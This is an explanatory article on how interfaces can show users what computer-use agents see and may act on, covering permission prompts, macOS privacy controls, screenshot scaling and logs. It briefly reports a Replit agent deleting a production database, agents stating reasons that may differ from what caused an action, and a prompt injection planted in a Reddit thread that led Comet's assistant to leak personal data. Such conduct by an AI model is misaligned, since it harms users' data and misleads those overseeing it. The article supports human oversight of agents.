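# Showing users what an AI agent can see and do on their computer

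## What does a computer-use agent take in, and what can it act on?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. People use these agents to fill in web forms, tidy spreadsheets or copy figures between unconnected programs. Older automation scripts follow fixed steps that a programmer wrote for one program, but a computer-use agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and chooses each step based on what is on the screen at that moment, so it can work in programs that nobody prepared for it. The user cannot tell from the instruction alone which windows the agent will read or where it will click, so the interface has to show this. What it can show depends on how the agent works.

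### The loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a four-step cycle. A developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as a request for a screenshot or a click at certain coordinates. The program carries out the calls and returns the results. The model then either sends more tool calls or, if it judges the task complete, answers in text. The last two steps repeat without user input.

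The model interacts with the computer only through an ordinary program, which relays every image the model receives and every click it makes. An interface can therefore show the user these inputs and outputs without relying on the model to report them.

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the same loop in mathematical notation. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, which includes every running process. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, a partial view of that state. Given the instruction *i*, it draws an action *a*ₜ:

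*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i* )

Here π is the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Practical agents add a memory of earlier observations. The state *s*ₜ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the agent cannot base its choice on a fact about the computer that never appeared in an observation.

An agent can also miss changes that happen between screenshots. Most of the research agents that Sager and colleagues reviewed capture the screen only after an action, on the assumption that nothing changes in between, but on a real desktop a new e-mail can arrive at any time. Claude can also send several actions as a batch, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure. The screenshot returns a picture, but the click and the typing need only return "OK". This confirms only that the program sent the input,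 not that it had the intended effect. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step.

### What the agent receives

A screenshot is the most general kind of observation, because almost every program a person can use appears on screen. It contains everything visible, relevant or not, but nothing scrolled out of view or hidden behind another window. Some agents capture the full display, some capture only the active application, and a few render a whole document that a person would have to scroll through. Many shrink the image before the model receives it. Claude can then zoom in by requesting one region again at full resolution.

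An accessibility tree is the structured list of buttons, fields and text that an application exposes to screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. The browser-automation tool Playwright turns this tree into lines of text. A button labelled "Submit" might carry the reference e12, and the model clicks it by naming e12 instead of a position on the screen. According to MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, OpenAI's Codex agent reads the tree of any open application on a Mac. This method depends on the quality of the tree, and Sager and colleagues note that Windows applications often expose incomplete or barely labelled ones because developers use so many different toolkits.

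On the web, an agent can also read the page's code, either as HTML or as the DOM, the browser's live, structured version of the page. This code is long and full of styling, so developers usually filter it first. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes several filters that keep only the elements likely to matter for the task, because redundant text can lead an agent to take wrong actions. After filtering, the model receives only part of the page the user sees.

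Sager and colleagues surveyed 87 agents from research between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 35 used text alone, but by 2024 images had become the most common input. Sager and colleagues argue for images because pages and programs label their parts too inconsistently for text to be reliable. Neither input has become standard in current products. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude both the accessibility tree and screenshots, and Google has developers return the current web address with each new screenshot. Screenshots make an agent much easier for a person to follow, because anyone can check one at a glance, whereas a list of several hundred elements with reference numbers has to be translated first.

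### What the agent can do

Claude's desktop toolset has 17 tools. Most of them perform mouse and keyboard actions, such as different kinds of clicks, dragging, scrolling, typing, and pressing and holding keys. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lists nine action types that do much the same things. An agent can open an application by clicking its icon or pressing a shortcut, though some systems offer a single command for it.

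These low-level actions aren't tied to a particular application. A click at a coordinate lands on whatever is there when the program carries it out, and typed text goes to whichever field has the keyboard focus. If a new window comes to the front between the screenshot and the keystrokes, the text goes to that window.

Other actions don't move the pointer. An agent with access to a page's structure can activate a button directly. OpenAI's guide also describes having the model write short scripts that inspect and operate a page, which suits long or repetitive work. A script can fill in fifty fields without moving the pointer.

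### Four questions about one task

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to copy exam scores from a PDF into a spreadsheet. The PDF reader and the spreadsheet are side by side, and a mail window is partly visible behind them. The teacher has allowed the agent to use the PDF reader and the spreadsheet, but not the mail program. The teacher may want to know four things, and each has a different answer.

The agent's access scope is the set of applications, windows, websites, files and tools that it may read or act on. Here it covers two applications. The teacher set this rule before the work began, and it holds whether or not the agent looks at either window.

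The agent may have received more or less than this, and a list of permitted applications would not show which. A screenshot of the full display includes the visible part of the mail window, with its senders and subject lines. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's desktop assistant, warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the allowed applications, and advises users to close sensitive files first. If the PDF runs to two pages and the agent never scrolls, the second page is within the access scope but does not appear in any of the observations.

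What an agent can act on may differ from what it can see. Anthropic gives the example of a click on a link in a mail program, which may open Chrome even though the user never granted access to Chrome. The company can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. In the teacher's case, a click on an e-mail address in the PDF might open a blank message in the mail program, so that the agent has changed something in an application it is not allowed to use or see. The mail window can also appear in the screenshot while the software refuses any click on it. Apple's macOS has separate permissions for seeing and acting. OpenAI's *Computer Use* page for Codex explains that the agent needs the Screen Recording permission to see an application and the Accessibility permission to click and type in it, with approval of individual applications as a further layer.

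The last item is the agent's stated reason, the text in which it says why it takes an action. Suppose the PDF gives a student called Dana 64 points, while the preview of a colleague's e-mail, visible at the edge of the screen, gives Dana's re-marked score as 71. The agent types 71 and writes that it is entering Dana's score from the PDF. It may have taken the number from the e-mail or misread the PDF. The stated reason would be the same either way, so the teacher could not tell which had happened.

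The format of the model's output reveals little about what prompted an action. In Anthropic's sample reply, a sentence about opening the browser to find a picture of a cat comes just before a click at the point (512, 742). The reply gives the click's location but doesn't identify the part of the screenshot that prompted it. Google attaches an "intent" field to each action of its Gemini 3.x models and describes it as explaining the model's reasoning. It is useful to have a stated reason next to the action, but the model generates that text too, and it may differ from what caused the action.

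### Terms for displays and for studies

Designers have three main ways to show users this information. A trace is the record of the agent's steps, including its plans, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. An overlay is a mark on top of the screen, such as an outline, a highlight or a second cursor, that shows what the agent sees or does. An evidence link connects an agent's statement to the screenshot, region or element that supports it. If the number 71 had an evidence link, the teacher could click it to go to the number's source, either the PDF or the e-mail.

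Researchers who test these displays with people use some specialized terms. A mental model is a user's beliefs about what a system can do, how it works and where its limits lie. A teacher who thinks the agent sees only the two permitted windows may have a wrong mental model. Appropriate reliance means accepting an agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A teacher fails to do this by discarding the whole spreadsheet because of Dana's score, or by never checking the agent's work. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher secretly plays the part of the system or prepares its output by hand. This lets researchers control exactly which errors participants meet, but it doesn't show whether a real agent would make the same ones.

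### Origins

This problem predates language models. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) prints excerpts from two conference debates between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He argued that people who can predict what a system does will take responsibility for the result. Maes answered that computers had become too complex, and their users too untrained, for people to do everything by hand, so they would have to delegate, as they do with car repairs. Their positions were closer by the end. Maes named understanding and control as the issues an agent's interface must settle, and Shneiderman urged the promoters of agents to show users what was happening so that they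 could supervise. Maes had, however, picked tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm compared with wrong exam scores.

Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which offered twelve principles for sharing control and illustrated them with a program called LookOut. LookOut read the e-mail that the user had just opened, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked a question or filled in a calendar entry. Horvitz reasoned that the program should act without asking only if acting has the higher expected utility for the user. Let *G* be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, compared with doing nothing, and *L* the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting is then better than doing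 nothing when *p* exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss is three times the benefit, the threshold is 0.75. Several of the principles apply directly to computer-use agents, such as letting people start and stop the automation easily, limiting the harm from wrong guesses and letting users refine the result. But Horvitz analysed the system's uncertainty about the user, and none of the twelve principles requires a system to show what it has read. LookOut had little need to, since it worked from the message the user was looking at.

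### What these agents can operate in late 2026

Companies say their computer-use agents can now work in most of what a person has on a desktop. Claude does this through Cowork and Claude Code in its desktop application on macOS and Windows, as a beta feature for individual subscribers. Anthropic says that no sandbox (a sealed-off environment) separates Claude from the user's applications. By default, Claude cannot use investment, trading or cryptocurrency applications. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows while the user does something else.

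OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three plugins for the ChatGPT desktop application. One operates desktop programs such as Numbers or Spotify, one uses a built-in browser, and one works in the user's regular Chrome, including sites where the user is already signed in. A Mac user can also share a single window as an "Appshot", which contains a screenshot plus any text the application makes available, which may include text not visible in the screenshot. OpenAI says Codex can see and act only in the applications the user allows, which is a narrower rule than Anthropic's. The teacher's mail window should therefore stay out of the observation. Codex cannot operate terminal programs or itself, because doing so could bypass its security policies. Google's Gemini 3.x models, which developers build into their own products, support browsers, phones and desktops.

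Much of this activity can happen without appearing on the screen. Claude in Cowork first uses connectors, which link directly to services such as Gmail or Google Drive. If there is no suitable connector, it uses a browser, and it clicks through desktop applications only when neither will work. If the teacher's spreadsheet is in Google Drive, Claude could enter the scores without any visible clicks, and an overlay would have nothing to outline.

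## How can an interface show which applications, windows and sites an agent may use?

The teacher who wants exam scores copied has allowed the agent to use two applications but not the mail program. The interface has to show that rule when the teacher sets it and again while the agent works. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users configure boundaries, such as permitted folders or services. Fifteen ask for approval of individual operations during the work. Several of the 21 products are coding agents, which work with files more than windows, so the counts are weak evidence of how well any product displays a boundary on a desktop.

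### Claude's approval prompt

Anthropic describes its prompt most fully in *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the documentation for the version of Claude Code that runs in a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands). The desktop application uses the same software to control the screen.

Computer use is off until the user enables it, and enabling it does not by itself give Claude access to any application. The first time in a session that Claude needs a particular application, a prompt appears. The prompt, which can cover several applications, lists their names, any extra permissions requested, such as clipboard access, and how many other applications Claude Code will hide. The user can allow the request for that session or deny it.

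In the teacher's case, the prompt would name the PDF reader and the spreadsheet but give only the number of other applications, so the teacher would have to look at the screen to work out that the mail program was among them. The line about the clipboard probably gets less attention than it should. The clipboard holds whatever the teacher last copied, which may have come from a program Claude cannot open.

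Application names alone can mislead users, because a few applications give access to nearly everything else on the computer. The prompt includes an extra warning for these. For terminals and programmers' editors such as VS Code, the warning is that access is equivalent to shell access, which means the power to run any command. For Finder, the Mac's file browser, it is that Claude can read or write any file, and for System Settings, that Claude can change system settings. Anthropic blocks none of these applications. Claude also needs approval for Finder before it can click the desktop or the Dock, the row of icons from which people open programs, so a user who only wants Claude to click an icon there has to approve the application with the warning about every file.

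Approving an application doesn't always give Claude full control of it. Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms, and it can click but not type in terminals and editors. It has full control of everything else. The rule for terminals makes sense because people type commands there, although an agent that can only click may still press a button that runs a program. Anthropic has a separate tool for browsers with its own permissions for each website, and letting Claude click freely in a browser window would let it bypass those permissions.

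According to Anthropic, the prompt does not show these levels. A user who approves VS Code therefore sees a warning about shell access but may never learn that Claude can only click there. Anthropic lists trading platforms as view-only in its command-line documentation but as blocked by default on its help page for the desktop assistant. The two versions of the product may simply differ, but the setting determines whether Claude can read the balance in a user's open brokerage account.

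### What hiding a window tells the user

When Claude takes control of the screen, Claude Code hides any visible applications that aren't approved and restores them when Claude finishes its turn. For example, if a teacher has a mail window and two approved windows open, only the mail window disappears.

A settings list could state the same rule, but the teacher would have to open it, remember it and match its names to the windows on the screen. If a fault left the mail program within Claude's reach, the list would still show two approved applications. With hiding, the teacher can notice such a fault because the mail window stays on the screen. Hiding the window also keeps its content out of screenshots of the display, including the preview of the colleague's e-mail with its different score for Dana.

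What is on the screen matches what Claude can reach, except for the terminal window where the user follows the session. That window stays visible, but Claude Code leaves it out of screenshots so that text from the session cannot feed back into the model. A user who doesn't know this will think Claude can see more than it can, which is safer than thinking it can see less.

The user cannot work in a hidden program, so hiding cannot be used in the background mode that the desktop version of Claude uses by default on recent versions of macOS. In that mode, the user's private windows and the agent's windows are open at the same time, and the user again relies on the list of approvals. People who would rather have Claude take over the screen can choose a setting named "Full control". The name is unfortunate because a user who wants a clearer boundary has to pick the option that sounds like the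 widest permission. Anthropic also uses the same phrase elsewhere for the highest level of access to a single application.

### Gemini and OpenWork

Google added computer use to its Gemini application for the Mac on 19 November 2026 (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that the user selects which applications Gemini may use, and that Gemini then works in a separate background window with a live preview and asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. According to Cross, Google's documentation describes code editors and developer tools as riskier because Gemini could run shell commands or change files through them. It also warns that Gemini can read login codes that appear in desktop or messaging applications. None of Claude's three warnings covers this second risk. A messaging application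 gives Gemini no control over the rest of the computer, but a user who approves it for one conversation also exposes the login codes that protect a bank account.

Gemini has a simpler way to set a boundary when the user only wants to ask about something on the screen. According to Google's page about the Mac application, the user chooses "Share window" and then picks one window, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. But if the user also turns on the macOS Accessibility permission, Gemini can read whole pages in the browser, so its access extends beyond what is visible in the window. The name "Accessibility" gives users no reason to expect this.

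OpenWork, whose agent also operates Mac applications, has instead removed the approvals. OpenWork's *use desktop apps* explains that the user sees no further prompts after granting the two macOS permissions. The user describes the task in chat, and OpenWork opens an application and selects its window. It captures only that window and displays it in a panel beside the agent's activity, with buttons to take over or stop. OpenWork does not operate terminals, system permission settings or itself. It masks password fields if the application marks them correctly, but applications may not do this for custom-built fields.

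OpenWork's boundary is tighter than Claude's at any given moment, because the agent is limited to one window and the user can see which one. But the user learns of the choice only after OpenWork has made it. OpenWork could open the mail program to check Dana's score, and the teacher would find out by watching the panel, whereas Claude would show a prompt first.

The makers disagree most about terminals. OpenWork excludes them, as OpenAI does for Codex. Anthropic allows clicks in them after a warning, and Google warns users about them. All four seem to agree that permission to use Terminal is much broader than permission to use Spotify, and that listing the two identically would hide the difference.

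### Websites

A teacher may have a bank, a mail service and the school's records open in one browser, so approving "Chrome" as a whole would tell them very little about what an agent may use. The browser tool Claude in Chrome limits access by website instead.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the most cautious, "Manually approve", Claude turns the user's request into a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. The user approves the plan or asks for changes. Claude then has to ask permission to use any site that isn't on the list.

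The plan has an advantage over an ordinary list of permissions because it shows the sites next to the task. If the school's gradebook were a website and the plan listed both it and the teacher's webmail, the teacher could ask why copying scores required webmail. A list on a settings page covers every task the user might request, so a user reading it has no particular task to check the sites against.

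The guide is less clear about what happens after approval. It first describes the mode as one where Claude pauses before each action. A few sentences later, it describes Claude as acting independently within the approved plan and checking again only before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Someone who read only the first description would expect much more control than the second offers.

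In the "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews each action and blocks any it judges unsafe. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions. The guide describes the plan only under the first mode, so a user who switches to another mode for speed probably also loses the advance view of the sites.

Some websites need approval for every action, whatever the plan. The user can allow one action, decline it, or choose "Always allow actions on this site". Even after the user chooses "Always allow", Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. A settings page lists the sites with lasting approval, lets the user revoke that approval and keeps a history. The guide describes no lasting permission to read a site without acting on it, although Anthropic distinguishes reading from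 acting for whole desktop applications. Such a permission would be useful for the teacher, who might want Claude to check the gradebook every week but never change it.

An organisation's administrator can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites or block particular ones. The guide advises users who cannot reach a site with Claude to ask the administrator, so an employee may learn of a restriction only when Claude cannot open a site.

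### Boundaries that grow

Each time a user chooses "always allow", the agent's access grows a little, and few users go back to reduce it. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep. They found no product with a principled way to reduce access once a task no longer needs it. As an example of the harm overly broad access can cause, they cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. They attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

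Wang and colleagues compare ways of restricting an agent by how much effort they require from the user and how strongly they protect. They rate approving each operation as high in both effort and protection. Setting a boundary in advance is moderate in both, and the boundary tends to drift. They also distinguish products that are open by default, such as Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, from products that are closed by default, such as Codex, which runs in a container without network access. Open defaults cause no friction until something goes wrong, while closed defaults interfere with legitimate work.

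Claude's desktop prompt falls between setting limits in advance and giving approval as the agent works. Claude starts without access to any application, and the user approves each one when Claude needs it. In the command-line version, approvals expire when the session ends. This keeps access from building up, but it is a crude method, since a teacher who runs the same task every Friday has to answer the same prompt each time. Gemini users also start by selecting what it may use, but Cross points out that "Always allow" carries over to later tasks, so Gemini's access can grow unnoticed. OpenWork requires the least effort because the user sets no boundaries between applications. Its protection consists of blocking a few programs for everyone.

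Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products relied on a second model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. From this they infer that experience has taught companies to keep people involved. The inference is weak, because companies copy one another and a prompt also moves responsibility onto the person who clicks "Allow". Claude in Chrome's automatic mode also already comes close to the kind of check they found in none of the products. Their doubts about approval are better founded, since a single coding task can set off dozens of prompts, and showing users a boundary doesn't protect them any better if they accept it without reading.

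### What macOS enforces

All the boundaries so far depend on the agent's maker, whose software displays and enforces them. The operating system can also refuse the agent's program access, whatever the maker intended. macOS does this through its Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, and it controls access to files separately. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* states that since version 10.15 every application must have the user's consent before it reads files in Documents, Downloads, the Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes.

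Until recently, macOS gave users little choice about which other programs an agent could control. In macOS 27.2, a single switch, "Device Control and Data Access", covered sending e-mail, recording the screen, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any application, according to a report quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). With that switch on, only the agent maker's own software could keep the agent out of the teacher's mail program.

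Full Disk Access is broader still for files, since it largely bypasses the consent rules for individual folders. On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that users would be able to grant it only "with very explicit user action" (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*). *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026) quotes Apple calling the matter critical in view of increasingly capable AI agents. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Apple's warning that some developers used the permission in ways that could expose files, e-mails, messages and browsing history, without users fully understanding the risk. Apple was objecting to this practice by developers, and cited agents as something that would make it more dangerous.

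Voorhees accepted the concern about agents but rejected Apple's description of Full Disk Access as a provision for backup programs. On Voorhees's Mac, launchers, a newsreader, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and an American football game had the permission. This is a problem for the display as much as for the policy, because if a football game and an AI agent appear in the same list with the same switch, the user cannot tell from the list which entry to worry about.

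### The macOS 27.3 betas

The new controls arrived in a test version, macOS 27.3 beta 2, on 16 November 2026. *System & App Protection Override*, by the Mac developer Tsai (2026), quotes Apple's developer notice, which announced a split of "Device Control and Data Access" into two settings. Each setting covers a different kind of program. "Accessibility" is for assistive technology, such as software for people who cannot use a mouse. "System & App Protection Override" is for programs that automate other programs, including agents. Tsai had expected one setting for reading and one for writing.

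The user can now choose which applications these automation programs may control. Chance Miller of 9to5Mac, whose report Hackett quotes, gives the example of a tool with access to Mail but not Messages. The teacher can therefore set the two-application rule in the operating system as well as in the agent's own settings. The user can also require a program to ask every time, and an indicator appears in the menu bar while one program controls another through the new setting.

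The screens confused Tsai. To add a program, the user clicks a plus button and then chooses particular applications or selects "Override System Protections". The second option opens a large dialog with a row of red buttons, one for each power the program would gain. The powers listed on Apple's support page include deleting all the user's data, browsing websites as the user and monitoring everything the user does. The option to choose particular applications uses the word "control", which means something else in an older pane about automation. The Accessibility pane also still describes programs that can control others as if they were the user, so the descriptions of the two halves of the split are much alike.

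Full Disk Access changed in a similar way, according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). The default button now lets the user choose folders. To give a program access to the whole disk, the user has to select "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data with a separate red button, turn the access on, enter a password and confirm once more. Afterwards, a red stop sign stays beside that program in the settings.

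Opinions differed on whether this informs people or only frightens them. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, thought the screens were carefully considered and better than the slapdash ones they replaced. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai also quotes, doubted that users would understand the consequences of each combination, and wanted the program to present the combination it needs. Peter Steinberger complained that developers had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could run unattended, but got new, scarier ones. Pogorelec reports that some testers also objected to the menu bar indicator because they could not dismiss it, even for programs they had long trusted.

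For agents, two gaps matter more than the wording of the dialogs. Permissions that users granted before the update remain in force, so an agent that already had access to the whole disk keeps it, and its user never sees the new screens. In beta 2, a program also could not specify to macOS which folders it needed or check which ones the user had granted, so an agent's own interface could not display its folder access correctly. Tsai also wanted a read-only option, which would let users share data without the risk that the program damages it.

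Apple closed part of this gap within weeks. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reported on 4 December that programs in beta 3 can ask for particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. Before the user decides, the prompt for these "Private Folders" shows how many e-mails or messages the program could reach, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026).

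Claude's prompt also includes a number, but it counts the applications Claude will *not* see, whereas Apple's counts what the user is about to expose. Apple's number seems more useful for a decision, because a user can't tell from the name "the Mail folder" whether it holds forty messages or forty thousand. Neither number reflects the content, and for the teacher a single message with a student's medical note may matter more than the rest of the folder.

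### Access that the lists leave out

All of these displays can be incomplete, and macOS provides the clearest case. When a user picks a file through the ordinary Open dialog, the system treats this as a sign that the user wants the program to have access. According to an investigation by Howard Oakley, quoted in Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, the system then lifts that program's restriction on the relevant protected folder without recording the change in the Privacy & Security settings. The program may then have unrestricted access to Documents while the settings show it as blocked or don't list it at all.

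Suppose the teacher once opened a PDF from Documents through an agent's Open dialog, and later switched off the agent's access to Documents. The agent could still read the folder even though the switch was off. Oakley found that this access lasts until the user enters an obscure command in Terminal and restarts the computer, but a reader of Tsai's blog replied that even this had not worked. Tsai, a professional Mac developer, had wrongly assumed that the access ended when the program quit, so most users will probably misunderstand it too.

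The lists have other faults. Tsai still gets reports from customers who add a program to Full Disk Access and then can't find it in the list. In *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple*, Tsai also relays one user's account of a program that could still search the Mail folder after the user withdrew its permission. The user reported this in September 2023, and Apple closed the case by early 2024 without identifying a security problem.

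An agent's name may also be missing because the permission belongs to another program. A command-line tool has no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS applies the permissions of the application that started the tool, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025). That application is usually Terminal. People who want their tools to read protected folders normally give Terminal Full Disk Access, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). A programmer who did so years ago for a backup script may have given the same access to any agent that runs commands there today, unless the agent's maker adds a sandbox. If Claude Code has trouble seeing the screen, Anthropic tells users to check that the *terminal* appears in the Screen Recording list.

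Claude Code, like Cowork, uses the screen only when no more direct method works. It can also connect directly to services, use the browser and run shell commands. The prompt that shows the names of applications and the number of hidden windows appears only for screen control. If the teacher's scores were in a plain text file, Claude could read them with a shell command without asking for access to the PDF reader or any other application.

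Claude can also have access to the teacher's mail while the mail window is hidden. A Gmail connector fetches messages from Google's servers, so hiding the window or denying a macOS permission doesn't stop it. The same messages may be on a webmail site in Chrome and in the Mail folder on the disk. To find out whether Claude can reach them, the teacher would have to check the application prompt, the list of connected services, the approved sites in the Chrome extension and the macOS privacy settings, and know that all four concern access to the same mail.

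## How can an interface show what the agent has actually seen on the screen?

Permissions limit what an agent may read, but they don't show what it has received. A teacher who wants to know whether Dana's score came from the PDF or from the e-mail preview has to know what was in the agent's observation at that step. For most agents, that observation only roughly matches the user's own screen, though it is natural to assume the two are the same. Microsoft encouraged this assumption in *Copilot on Windows* (2025), which announced that users could share their whole desktop with the Copilot assistant and said that Copilot "can see what you see".

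### A smaller picture

Claude Code shrinks every screenshot before sending it to the model. In Anthropic's example, a screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro measures 3456 by 2234 pixels, and the model receives an image of about 1372 by 887, which has about 16% as many pixels. Each side shrinks by a factor of about 2.5, so a digit 20 pixels high on the screen is about 8 pixels high in the model's copy.

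The size follows from a limit on how much of an image the model can process. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a page for developers, Claude divides an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. For an image of width *w* and height *h*, the standard limit is

⌈*w* / 28⌉ × ⌈*h* / 28⌉ ≤ 1568

where the brackets mean rounding up. Neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels either. An image of 1372 by 887 pixels takes 49 patches across and 32 down, which makes exactly 1,568. Some Claude models have a higher limit of 4,784 patches. By the same rule they could receive this screen at about 2380 by 1540 pixels, or a little under half of the original pixels, although Anthropic's page on Claude Code gives only the smaller size. The same screen can therefore look much sharper to one model than to another, and nothing on the user's display changes.

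Small items lose the most detail when a screenshot is scaled down. Anthropic calculates in *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display ends up about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 image. Claude's zoom helps only if the developer has switched it on, and a model that has misread a 64 as an 84 may not detect the mistake and so may not zoom in. Claude Code has no setting for the size of the reduced image. Anthropic tells users to enlarge the text in the application instead, but they have to know that the text was too small to do this.

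### What only one side can see

Some things on the user's screen never reach the model. Claude Code, for example, leaves the terminal window out of its screenshots. A program that captures only the web page also misses dropdown menus that belong to the operating system, so the user sees an open menu that the model doesn't receive. Anthropic warns developers that the model then appears to be failing the task, when in fact it can't see the menu it needs. Copilot also cannot analyse copy-protected material, even if it is playing in a window the user has shared.

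The teacher may also have read a part of the PDF to which the agent never scrolled, and assume that the agent knows it.

An agent that reads a page's code may also receive information that the browser never displays, as *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, a school's web gradebook might show a name and a score but keep the student's identity number in a hidden field. The accessibility tree can also contain labels that are written for screen readers and don't appear on the page. Even an exact copy of the screen would not show the teacher this hidden information.

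Observations also disappear from the model's working memory. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot takes up 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input, so a memory of 200,000 tokens can fill up in well under 100 screenshots. Anthropic suggests that developers keep the latest three and replace older ones, 25 at a time, with the words "Image omitted". The model then has between a handful and 28 screenshots at any moment. For longer tasks, a written summary replaces the earlier history. If the agent looked at the first page of the PDF at step 5 and fills in the last score at step 60, it may be working from its own notes.

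### Outlines

The simplest display marks the area the agent can see. During a Copilot Vision session, Microsoft puts a glowing orange outline around the screen or application the user has shared. Perplexity's Comet browser gives a page a slight inner glow when its assistant is working there, according to Shape of AI's *Shared vision*, a guide to interface design for AI. The guide recommends keeping such marks on the screen as long as the AI can see the area.

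An outline around the shared area takes no effort to read. If the teacher meant to share the spreadsheet but shared the whole desktop, a line around the entire screen makes the mistake obvious. But the outline doesn't show when the software took a picture, how sharp the picture was, or whether any hidden text was captured with it.

The orange line also doesn't reliably show what information is still available to the assistant. Microsoft says that Copilot can answer questions about windows shared earlier in the session even when they are no longer open in front of the user. When the session ends, Copilot stops observing and the shared context is cleared. However, Microsoft may keep session data for up to 47 hours in case the user submits feedback, so some data may remain after the line disappears.

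Shape of AI also warns that instructions planted in a Reddit thread could make Comet's assistant give away a user's personal information, as the browser company Brave showed. The page would presumably have glowed as usual during the attack, since the glow shows only that the assistant is active.

### The image itself, and a log of images

An interface could instead show the user the exact image the model received. This should be easy with Anthropic's current tools. Anthropic now rejects computer-use screenshots that are too large, so the developer's program has to shrink them first and already has a copy of what the model receives. In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic still warned that its service would silently shrink oversized images, so a developer who displayed the original screenshot would have shown the user a sharper picture than the model had.

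If the interface showed the exact image the agent received, the teacher could notice that the digits are blurred, that the mail window is in the picture, or that an open menu is missing. A live preview is less useful for this. OpenAI's Operator, for example, displayed the agent's browser inside the conversation and updated it in real time. This kind of preview is pleasant to follow, but it also shows things that appear and disappear between the agent's screenshots, which the agent never sees.

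A screenshot leaves out whatever the model received as text. An interface could print the accessibility tree beside it, but few users would read the tree. The screenshot also doesn't show which part of the picture affected the agent's choice.

A log of screenshots lets the user look back at what the agent captured at each step. Anthropic advises developers to record a screenshot at each step so that they can later find out what went wrong, and Shape of AI suggests including screenshots in the record that users see. The teacher could then open the step at which the agent entered Dana's score and check whether the e-mail preview was in the screenshot. To be accurate, the log would also have to mark the screenshots that the program later dropped from the model's memory. Otherwise the teacher would see the first page of the PDF at step 5 and assume that the agent still had it at step 60.

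Keeping a log creates a new collection of private images. Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied how much such images can reveal in *PriMobiBench*. They built 320 runs of a phone agent across 16 Android applications, each with an invented user, and placed 2,960 pieces of private information in the screenshots. A run had 11.4 screenshots on average and about nine private items, from names and bank cards to hints about health or income. They chose that density because it seemed realistic to them, so it is an informed guess about real phones.

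Tests of what models could recover from the images provide better evidence. Cen and colleagues tested five models. The best, GPT-5-mini, recognised 82.5% of the items according to one of their tables and 74.7% according to an earlier passage. It also got about 70% of the invented users' characteristics right when it combined the evidence from a whole run. These figures probably understate what a current model could infer, because stronger models generally did better and GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026.

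### PrivWeb: masking that the user can watch

Several research groups have built filters that remove private material from an observation before it leaves the user's control. With a filter in place, what the model receives differs from what is on the user's screen, and users need some way to see the difference.

Zhang and colleagues first interviewed 15 people in China who had used agents such as Operator, Manus or Claude's computer use. All but one were men and 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were not typical users. Even so, many had no clear idea what these agents collected. Screenshots worried the interviewees most, and one wanted to see each captured image and whether the software had blurred anything in it. They also disliked interruptions, and one had no intention of ever reading the documentation.

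When an agent asks for a page, the browser add-on PrivWeb collects the page's text, and a small language model on the user's computer picks out the private items. PrivWeb then either deletes these from the page code or redraws the page without them and takes the screenshot from that version. It blocks every private item it detects unless the user allows the agent to see it.

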